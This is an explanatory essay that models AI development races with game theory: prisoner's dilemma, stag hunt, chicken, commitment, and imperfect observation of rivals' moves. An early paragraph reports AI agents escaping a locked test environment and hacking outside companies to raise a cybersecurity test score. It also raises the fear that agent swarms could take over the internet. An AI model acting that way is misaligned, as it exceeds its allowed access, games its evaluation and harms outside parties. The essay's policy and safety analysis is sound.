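# AI development races: order of entry, the advantage of being first, and whether the outcome can be steered

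## What is an AI development race, and what would it mean to steer one?

An AI development race is a competition in which each developer of advanced AI gains from being ahead of its rivals, while some of the danger from their speed falls on all of them. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a state, such as the United States or China, that builds AI at the frontier. Each developer can either race, which means developing at full speed, or hold back, which means developing more slowly, pausing, or taking full precautions.

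The first-mover advantage is the extra profit or power that goes to whoever develops or releases an AI system first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, trace it to several sources. A company with a lead can patent its innovations or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch to another supplier, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. Testing and other precautions take time, so a developer that takes them risks losing more when the first-mover advantage is large. The race may also continue indefinitely, with developers competing to stay ahead.

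The shared hazard is the risk of a catastrophe that harms every developer, whoever causes it. A small incident in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That would harm careful developers as well as careless ones.

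The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. The signatories wrote that the world may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Governments have the same worry about one another. "We can't pause," a US Treasury official said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "because the Chinese won't pause".

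Some scholars reject the word "race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition between the United States and China is neither a race nor worth pursuing, although the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The word matters because calling a situation a race assumes that coming second is much worse than coming first. Game theory can make that assumption explicit and show what changes if it is wrong.

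### A small game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The people or groups choosing are called players, and a payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the players are two states, each choosing whether to race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. The model's variables are the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and the uncertainty of the technology.

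A simpler game is enough to introduce the tools. Two developers, A and B, each choose without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. The payoffs are illustrative and already include each developer's share of the danger.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by holding back too and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 4 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever B does. The same goes for B, so both race and each gets 4.

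Both developers racing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A developer that held back alone would fall from 4 to 0. Yet each would get 8 if both held back, so an equilibrium can be stable in this narrow sense and still be worse for every player than another outcome in the same table. Game theorists call a game with this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that term for the companies' position in July 2026.

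Some more elaborate games also have bleak equilibria. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which developers race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe strikes every player, so a developer suffers the same harm from it whether it goes first or second, and the size of that harm doesn't affect its choice.

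The table includes only A's and B's payoffs. Customers and the public also have payoffs, which can conflict with the developers'. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies involved but helps their customers. An agreement that both developers like may therefore be a safety measure or a cartel, and either could be an equilibrium. The table also leaves out that precaution comes in degrees, and that rivals may disagree about whether a company is keeping a promise.

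If a government fines each developer 3 for racing, the payoff from racing alone falls from 10 to 7, and the payoff from racing together falls from 4 to 1 each. A now does better to hold back if B holds back (8 against 7) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Neither choice is dominant any longer, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

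A game can have several equilibria because a player's best choice may depend on what it expects the others to do, and more than one set of expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 8p to A, and racing is worth 7p + (1 − p), or 6p + 1, so holding back is better only when p is above one half. Two developers that both want the outcome worth 8 can end up with 1 each if neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

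The calculation changes if A chooses first and B sees the choice before making its own. Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last move first. With the fine in place, B's best reply is to copy A. A can predict this, so it expects 8 from holding back and 1 from racing, and it holds back. Without the fine, B would race whatever A did, so A would get 0 from holding back and 4 from racing, and it would race too.

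The last tool is commitment, an action or contract that prevents or penalizes changing one's choice later. Suppose that, in the original table without the fine, A signs a contract to copy whatever B does. B now gets 8 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it holds back. A would then be tempted to break the contract and race, which would give it 10 instead of 8. The contract works only if the penalty for breaking it is more than the 2 A would gain, and only if B knows that.

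### Three meanings of "first"

Much confusion about AI races comes from the word "first", which can mean first to enter the field, first to reach a capability or release a product, or first to announce a choice.

Order of entry depends on when each developer started work. The leader is the developer that is ahead at a given moment, and a laggard is one that is behind. An early entrant is not necessarily the leader. DeepMind began work in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021, and both are now at the frontier. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants have advantages too, since they can free-ride on the front-runner's research, learn from its experience of the market, and act when the regulations are clearer. Some business scholars have argued that these benefits often outweigh those of entering early.

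The first-mover advantage belongs to whoever is first to reach a capability or release a product. A company can reach a capability before it releases a product that has it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Until a company discloses such a capability, its rivals may not know how far ahead it is.

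A developer can also be the first to announce a choice that others can see. Game theorists call this moving first, and even a developer that is behind technically can do it. Axios describes Anthropic as the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, on June 4, 2026. That call left Anthropic free to keep racing. The company went further in September, when Amodei committed it to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

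"The first mover has the advantage" is true almost by definition when moving means releasing, but it can be false when moving means announcing. In the original table, a developer that commits first, and unconditionally, to holding back gets 0 while its rival gets 10.

### Four levers, and two things to do with them

Steering a race means deliberately changing the players' payoffs, what they know, the order in which they move or the commitments they can make, in order to bring about a chosen outcome. The change can make that outcome the equilibrium or, if it is already an equilibrium, lead the players to it.

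The most familiar way to steer a race is to change the payoffs. Fines, liability for damage and customers' willingness to pay for safety all do this. Askell and colleagues list four changes that make cooperation more attractive, each corresponding to a number in the table: raising the 8 that developers get from holding back together, raising the 0 that a developer gets from holding back alone, lowering the 10 from racing alone, and lowering the 4 from racing together. They add a fifth factor, trust, which is the probability p.

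Trust depends largely on information. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research on new capabilities, safety research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Rivals could then see whether a company was holding back. Information can also change how developers perceive the payoffs. A developer that learns racing is more dangerous to itself than it had thought may respond as it would to a fine for racing.

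The examples above also show the other two levers. Once the fine was in place, letting A choose first, with B watching, led both to hold back. The contract to copy B had the same effect without a fine. Such contracts are one form of conditional pledge, a promise to hold back that binds only if named others do the same.

A steerer may use any of these levers to create an equilibrium or to select one that already exists. In the original table, both developers holding back is not an equilibrium. A fine for racing makes it one if the fine exceeds 2, the gain from racing against a rival that holds back. If the fine is between 2 and 4, both racing is also an equilibrium, so somebody still has to move the developers from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Above 4, holding back is the dominant choice, so both holding back is the only equilibrium.

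In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three regions in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria. When it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. The size of the risk matters here, unlike in *Strategic Preemption*, because a leader that pauses reduces the risk it faces.

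Faster safety progress favours pacing, but in the version of the model where risk rises in proportion to how far the AI is ahead of safety, even safety progress almost as fast as the maximum development speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Someone trying to steer the race could therefore spend heavily on safety research and still face the problem of selecting between equilibria. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also took some of society's losses into account.

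It matters which of the two tasks a steerer faces. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in a stag hunt a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, so the hard part is verification and assurance. That is right for a stag hunt, but in the original table the same assurance would not help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would race and collect 10.

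### Who might steer

A government has the most ways to steer the companies in its territory, since it can fine, license, inspect and enforce contracts. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. It suggests that the United States may do well to start with domestic rules and try to expand them internationally. But a state that steers its own companies also competes in the race between states, which is the difficulty behind the Treasury official's remark.

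A leading developer can set an example that rivals find hard to ignore, even though it has no power to fine them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always became more interested in the practice. He also concedes that this influence works best when the developer is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own recollection, and as chief executive he has a stake in the strategy. It also concerns practices that help with hiring, which are easier to copy than a slower pace of development.

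Developers could also act as a group. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while defending competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will require government support. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quoted Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part.

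Funders and customers steer the race by changing developers' payoffs, intentionally or not, and they can push towards speed as easily as towards caution. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts among industry insiders that the race can be reconciled with safety at all, and its headline puts $7 trillion at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, some of their start-up customers were alarmed, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

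## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an agreement to slow AI is hopeless usually assume that a developer does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for states in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argues that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also realize that falling months behind could leave it behind for good. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly start a crash programme and the temptation to do so would be too great.

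Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could overpower the other by cheating. An agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a cheater could gain a huge advantage. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, an AI treaty has the same weakness. He would rather see the democracies build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once it is clear that China can't win.

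In that passage, Aschenbrenner mentions two motives that game theorists distinguish, "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)", but doesn't use the term "prisoner's dilemma". A developer with the incentive is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one with only the fear is in a stag hunt, where reassurance might be enough to keep it from racing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that building a superintelligence that might escape control is more like firing nuclear weapons than like building them. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a country that has one can take 2 from a rival that doesn't. A lone builder gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Firing the weapons has different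 payoffs when both sides can retaliate. In the post's example, a country that strikes first ends up with −2, against 0 if nobody strikes, so it has no reason to attack unless it expects to be attacked. If it does expect an attack, striking gives it −4 and refraining gives it −5.

### When the winner may lose control

The post's model has three main quantities, W, D and q. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gains W and the other developer loses W. If it escapes control, each developer loses D. The probability of that catastrophe is q. If neither developer builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0.

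Suppose B holds back. If A races, it gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so racing is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average. Holding back is worth 0. The two are equal when (1 − q)W = qD, which gives the crossover:

q = W / (W + D)

Below this value A gains by racing alone, and above it A loses.

Now suppose B races. In the model, only the first superintelligence matters and either developer would run the same risk in building it, so the chance of catastrophe is q whether or not A joins in. Racing gives A an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, so A races too unless catastrophe is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt above it.

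For example, let winning be worth 100, losing −100 and catastrophe −900. The crossover is then 100/1000, or 10%. These are the payoffs on either side of it:

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −140 | −45 |
| 15% | 0 | −50 | −220 | −135 |

The lone racer's 50 in the first row is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900. When both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from catastrophe. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, each developer races whatever the other does, and both get −45 when they could have had 0 by holding back. At 15%, a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, because racing would lose it 50. If it expects its rival to race, it will race as well, because −135 is better than −220.

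The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is 9 times as bad, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, which the post describes as plausible, the crossover is 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero". The post concludes that, by the company leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. But this also depends on how much worse than losing out they think a catastrophe would be, which can't be inferred from a probability alone.

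### The safer bet

Suppose the risk is 15%, which makes the game a stag hunt. A doesn't know what B will do, so it treats B's two choices as equally likely. Holding back gives A either 0 or −220, an average of −110. Racing gives it −50 or −135, an average of −92.5. Racing therefore has the better average payoff for A, although both developers would be better off if both held back.

Game theorists call the safer bet the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, according to lecture notes from MIT, it is the best reply to a rival that is equally likely to make either choice. In the example, holding back is worth −50 − 400q against such a rival and racing is worth 50 − 950q. The two values are equal when q is 2/11, or about 18%. When q is between 10% and 18%, it is an equilibrium for both players to hold back, but racing is still the safer bet.

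A developer that knows something about its rival can estimate the chance that the rival will hold back, rather than assume even odds. A will hold back only if the probability that B will hold back is above (1 − q)/9q, where q is the risk of catastrophe. An agreement therefore needs less trust when the technology is more dangerous, with the required probability falling from 81% at a 12% risk to 63% at 15% and 44% at 20%.

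Katzke and Futerman (2024) rely on this relationship in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and argue that because racing is so dangerous, methods for verifying an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. They say the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This holds in the example when the gap widens because q rises, but it doesn't hold for every danger. Suppose B's racing also created a risk of war that left A worse off by another 100, whether or not A raced. Mutual racing would then be much worse for A, but A would still need 63% confidence at a risk of 15%, because its own choice wouldn't affect the extra loss.

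*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a theoretical reason to expect players to choose the safer bet. It studies players who each observe the payoffs with a small error. Suppose each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of q. A developer whose estimate is below 10% races. One whose estimate is just above 10% knows that its rival's may well be below 10%, so it races too. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can foresee this and also races, and so on up to about 18%, where a 50% chance that the rival will race is no longer enough to make racing worthwhile. The paper proves that as the errors approach zero, this kind of reasoning leads players in two-by-two games to the risk-dominant choice.

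*The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Subjects chose the cooperative action more often when it was risk dominant, but their behaviour still varied widely. An earlier version of the study described risk dominance as neither necessary nor sufficient for the efficient outcome. The 18% line is therefore better read as roughly where cooperation becomes easier, not where it begins. Laboratory subjects also don't face a catastrophe if they misjudge each other.

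The cost of losing also affects which choice is safer. It has no effect on the crossover, as the post correctly notes, because a developer can't lose to a rival that holds back. But if losing were as bad as catastrophe, at −900 instead of −100, racing would remain the safer choice until q reached 40%. At a risk of 15%, A would need to be about 89% sure that B would hold back, up from 63%. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. But defeat is guaranteed only if the rival is going to race, and an agreement is meant to settle whether it will.

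### How much is winning worth?

The example assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, because the winner could use the reachable universe's resources for its own values. If winning were worth 900, the crossover would be 50%, and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

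The reader first dismissed this because real decision-makers don't reason that way, but then reconsidered, because getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author answered that government leaders probably don't consider life extension, but the heads of AI companies might. If so, companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments were in a stag hunt, even if both had the same estimate of the danger.

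Others think people overestimate the prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman argue instead that an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. On that view, W and D rise together, so a bigger prize need not raise the crossover, which depends only on their ratio.

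Losing the race might also be less bad than the example assumes, particularly if the winner has similar values. If losing reduced a developer's payoff by only 20, both developers would prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever q was below about 4%. In this situation, called a deadlock, no agreement to slow down would appeal to both. A large technical lead can make the leader alone prefer a race to mutual restraint.

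### A second dangerous AI and a second speed

The model also assumes that the loser's AI is harmless, because the winner's would prevent or defeat it. Without this assumption, joining a race adds to the danger. Suppose both developers finish their AIs, each AI has a 15% chance of escaping control, and either could cause the catastrophe. The total risk is then almost 28%, and holding back is now better whatever the rival does. Against a racing rival, a developer that holds back still gets −220, while one that races gets about −250.

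In this version the game is a stag hunt only when the risk is between 10% and about 11%. Below that range it is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above it each developer holds back even without assurance that the other will. If an escape by the loser's AI caused a catastrophe only half the time, the upper limit would be about 22%. Competition could have a similar effect by making developers careless. If one racer creates a 15% risk, holding back becomes the best reply to racing when a second racer would raise the risk above about 24%.

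A pause would be less stable if developers had more than two choices. Suppose fast development carries a 15% risk and careful development a 5% risk. If B pauses, A loses 50 by building fast but gains 50 by building carefully. A full pause is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the risk of fast development is enough to deter both developers. Progress in safety research could therefore weaken a pause by giving each side a tempting alternative.

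It could still be an equilibrium for both developers to be careful. Suppose a fast developer beats a careful one three times out of four. If B is careful, A gets −45 by being careful too and −72.5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A does better by going fast too. The developers would therefore face a stag hunt over how carefully to build, and a prisoner's dilemma over whether to build at all.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organization RAND, also study a choice of speed rather than a choice of whether to build. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. One of them is certain to develop it. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance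 of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > c

and a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt, if c is larger than the left-hand side.

Suppose the first prize is 100, the second is 20 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate and each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both stayed at the baseline speed. If the shared cost is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets 44 instead of 60, so an agreement to stay at the baseline can hold. But accelerating is the safer bet until the shared cost reaches 48, twice the gain from accelerating alone. As in the post's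 model, an agreement is possible at some levels of danger where a nervous country would not risk it.

The post and the RAND model differ mainly in how they treat second place. In the post, nobody wins or loses under mutual restraint, so how bad it is to lose has no effect on the crossover. In the RAND model, one country always comes second, even when both are careful, and the worse second place is, the more tempting it is to accelerate. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling permanently behind is therefore a stronger objection to an agreement on speed than to a complete pause.

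Abraham and colleagues list conditions that would change their results. For example, second place might be better than first, or a country that accelerated development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed it down. They also analyse a race over many rounds, in which the returns from ordinary AI progress matter too.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

Both models assume that the players agree about the danger, but experts disagree about it and real developers may too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game as belonging to different "worlds". It cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or higher. That 10% is almost exactly the crossover in the example, so the researchers were divided over which side of it the risk falls on.

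Suppose developer A puts the risk at 5%, developer B puts it at 15%, and each knows the other's view. A races whatever B does, because it expects racing to yield 50 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −45 instead of −140 if B races. B would hold back if A did, but it knows A will race, so it races too, expecting −135 instead of −220. The only equilibrium is for both to race. One optimistic developer is enough to cause this, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

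Anyone trying to steer the outcome should therefore concentrate on the optimist, A. Fining A more than 50 for racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, as would evidence that convinced A the risk was above 10%. Evidence that made B more worried would achieve much less, since B is already willing to hold back if A does. A treaty would need to assure B that A will hold back, and include a penalty to keep A from cheating.

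Developers can also end up racing because they misjudge each other's beliefs about the risk. If both put the risk at 15% but each wrongly thought the other put it at 5%, each would expect the other to race, and both would race. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Developers may also disagree about who is dangerous. Suppose each thinks its own AI has a 5% chance of escaping control and its rival's has a 15% chance. Each then values racing alone at 50, staying out while its rival races at −220, and a race between them at −85. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each developer thinks its rival would be foolish to race. In Time in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace discussed this kind of argument, that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future. She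 replied that the AI itself may win, in which case a developer can lose by rushing.

We can't tell which game companies are in from the fact that they are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, compared them to chess champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the example, developers might race at a risk of 5% because it is their best choice, and at 15% either because they don't trust each other or because they wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. That last belief can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that hears everyone call the race a prisoner's dilemma has less reason to be 63% sure that its rival will hold back.

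## Does it matter who moves first?

In the last section, the two developers chose at the same time. Here A chooses first, and B sees that choice before making its own. The payoffs are still 100 for winning, −100 for losing and −900 for catastrophe. The table shows B's best reply to each move A could make.

| Chance of catastrophe | A's move | B's best reply | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
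| 15% | Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | Race | Race | −135 | −135 |
| 5% | Hold back | Race | −140 | 50 |
| 5% | Race | Race | −45 | −45 |

At a 15% risk, B does best to copy A. A therefore expects 0 from holding back and −135 from racing, so it holds back and B does too. When the developers move simultaneously, both racing is also an equilibrium, but it disappears once B can see what A has done. It doesn't matter which developer goes first, since both end up with 0 either way.

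At a 5% risk, B races whatever A does. A therefore gets −45 if it races and −140 if it doesn't, so it races too, and the result is the same as before. Moving in turn removes a developer's doubt about what its rival will do, but that doubt doesn't cause the race in a prisoner's dilemma.

A may still be unsure how B sees the danger. Suppose A puts the risk at 15% but thinks B might be an optimist who will race regardless. If A holds back first, it gets 0 if B is worried and −220 if B is an optimist. If A races first, it gets −135 either way. Holding back is therefore better if A is at least 39% sure that B shares its worry, compared with 63% when they moved together. The threshold is lower because B now sees A's move and will race if A does, so A can no longer hope to get −50 instead of −135 by racing while B holds back.

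### Promises and threats

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic account of how a player can gain by giving up some of its own options. A player that binds itself to one action, whatever happens, has in effect moved first. A player can also bind itself to a reply. A threat commits it to answer an unwelcome move in a way that would hurt itself as well as the other player, and a promise commits it to answer a welcome move in a way that leaves it worse off than if it broke the promise. Schelling pointed out that a player has to accept this loss when its threat fails, but when its promise succeeds.

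A contract to copy the rival, like the one in the first small game, also works here. If B signs one when the risk is 5%, both developers end up with 0 instead of −45, as long as the penalty for breaking it is more than 50. B would race against a racing rival even without the contract, so the contract only changes what B does if A holds back. This part of the commitment is a promise in Schelling's sense, because B could then get 50 by racing but has agreed not to.

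Schelling described several ways to make a promise believable. A player can hand over something valuable that it forfeits if it cheats, stake its reputation in public, or give the decision to an agent with strict instructions. It can also break a large bargain into small steps. In the example, A risks losing 95 by holding back first, the difference between −45 and −140. If the developers could slow down in ten equal stages, A would risk about 9.5 before it found out whether B was following. B could still cheat at the last stage, when it has no further cooperation to protect. With a contract that binds each developer only if the other signs, neither would have to go first.

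### When moving first means taking the prize

In some games, the first mover gains by being aggressive. The standard example is chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die.

A race becomes a game of chicken if racing alone is tempting but racing together is disastrous. Suppose a lone racer runs a 5% risk of catastrophe, but competition makes developers so careless that the risk rises to 20% when both race. A lone racer still gets 50 and its rival −140, while two racers now get −180 each. If A races, B therefore does better to hold back. In each of the two equilibria, one developer races and the other holds back. Both developers prefer to be the racer, so if A moves first, it races and B holds back.

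B can reverse this with a credible threat, by binding itself to race whenever A does. A then gets −180 if it races and −140 if it holds back, because B has not promised to hold back too and will race alone. A therefore holds back and B gets 50. For both developers to get 0, B would also need to promise to hold back if A does. Since commitment is so valuable here, each developer may hurry to commit first, and if both irrevocably commit to racing, both get −180.

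People don't always give way as the theory predicts. In an experiment on contributions to a public good, the economist Simon Gächter and his coauthors found that first movers who were predicted to gain by leaving others to contribute didn't get that advantage. Second movers were willing to punish them for trying, but unwilling to reward first movers who contributed.

Economists have a similar model, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, of a market leader. Two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total quantity. If they choose quantities at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm can commit to a quantity first, it makes 60 units. The other then does best to make 30, so the leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900.

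*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that in any two-player game, a leader that can commit to any strategy, including a random mixture of actions, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In the running example, A gets 0 as leader at a 15% risk and −45 at a 5% risk, and in chicken it gets 50. Each equals A's best payoff when the developers move simultaneously. The follower has no such guarantee, and in chicken B gets −140.

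The first mover's best policy depends on how its rival responds to speed. It does better to push hard if the rival will back off, as in chicken and Stackelberg's market, but to show restraint if the rival will speed up too, as in the stag hunt. A government that wanted its leading company to set an example would need to know which response to expect, because the same visible lead could encourage restraint in one case and an attempt to dominate in the other.

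Moving first is also tempting if it takes away the rival's chance to reply. Root examines this possibility for the United States and China in a series of models, not in a single game where the countries take turns. The first model is a one-shot game that ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds, in order, "wonder weapons" made possible by breakthroughs in AI, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) and the spread of the technology.

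The running example suggests why a larger shared danger might not be enough if strikes are possible. Suppose A could knock B out of the race before B chose. At a 5% risk, A could then race alone and get 50 instead of −45. At 15%, A would gain nothing by striking if B was going to hold back, but would avoid a loss of 135 if B was going to race. Any strike would also bring losses of its own. Still, in a stag hunt, a country that fears its rival will race has a reason to strike, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

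### When the first move is hard to see

These results assume that the second mover sees the first move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) drops that assumption and finds that even a slight error in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

This can happen in Stackelberg's market. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will make 60 units, and so makes 30. The leader could then earn 2,025 instead of 1,800 by cutting its output to 45. A follower with perfect information would notice the cut and make more itself. But if its information sometimes contains errors, a follower that is certain of the 60 will dismiss a reading of 45 as a mistake, so the leader gains by cutting. The follower can work this out, so it won't expect the leader to make 60 in the first place. The only stable quantities are 40 each, as if neither firm had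 moved first.

In the running example at a 15% risk, the same reasoning brings back the bad equilibrium. If B is certain that A will race, B assumes any report that A is holding back is wrong, so B races. A knows that B will ignore the evidence, so A races too. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but letting A go first no longer guarantees it.

This argument depends on B being almost certain beforehand that A will not hold back. Suppose B receives a report that is right 99% of the time. If B initially gave A even a 2% chance of holding back, a report that A has done so will raise B's confidence above the 63% it needs to hold back too. B must start with at least 16% confidence if the report is right 90% of the time, and at least 42% if it is right 70% of the time. An imperfect report can therefore be enough to change B's decision, but the less accurate it is, the more B must already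 have trusted A.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, made a related objection. They showed that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if players never randomize. His game also has an equilibrium in which they do, and when the errors are small its outcome is close to that of the game with perfect information. If the leader occasionally departs from its usual action, the follower can't dismiss every surprising report as an error, so the reports matter again.

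*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's result in the laboratory, using four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality, and found no support for it among experienced players. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, and one equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment. The first mover's choice may therefore still influence a rival that can investigate it and has a reason to.

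### Secret training runs

A company can show that it is racing by releasing a model. Showing that it is holding back is harder, because it must convince its rival that no training run is under way in any of its data centres. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a similar difficulty, in which rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

When the risk is 15%, A has no reason to cheat, since racing in secret would give it −50 instead of 0. Secrecy is still a problem because B can't see that A is holding back, and an announcement from A wouldn't solve this. A developer that planned to race would make the same announcement, because it would get −50 if B held back and −135 if B raced. B would therefore learn little from it.

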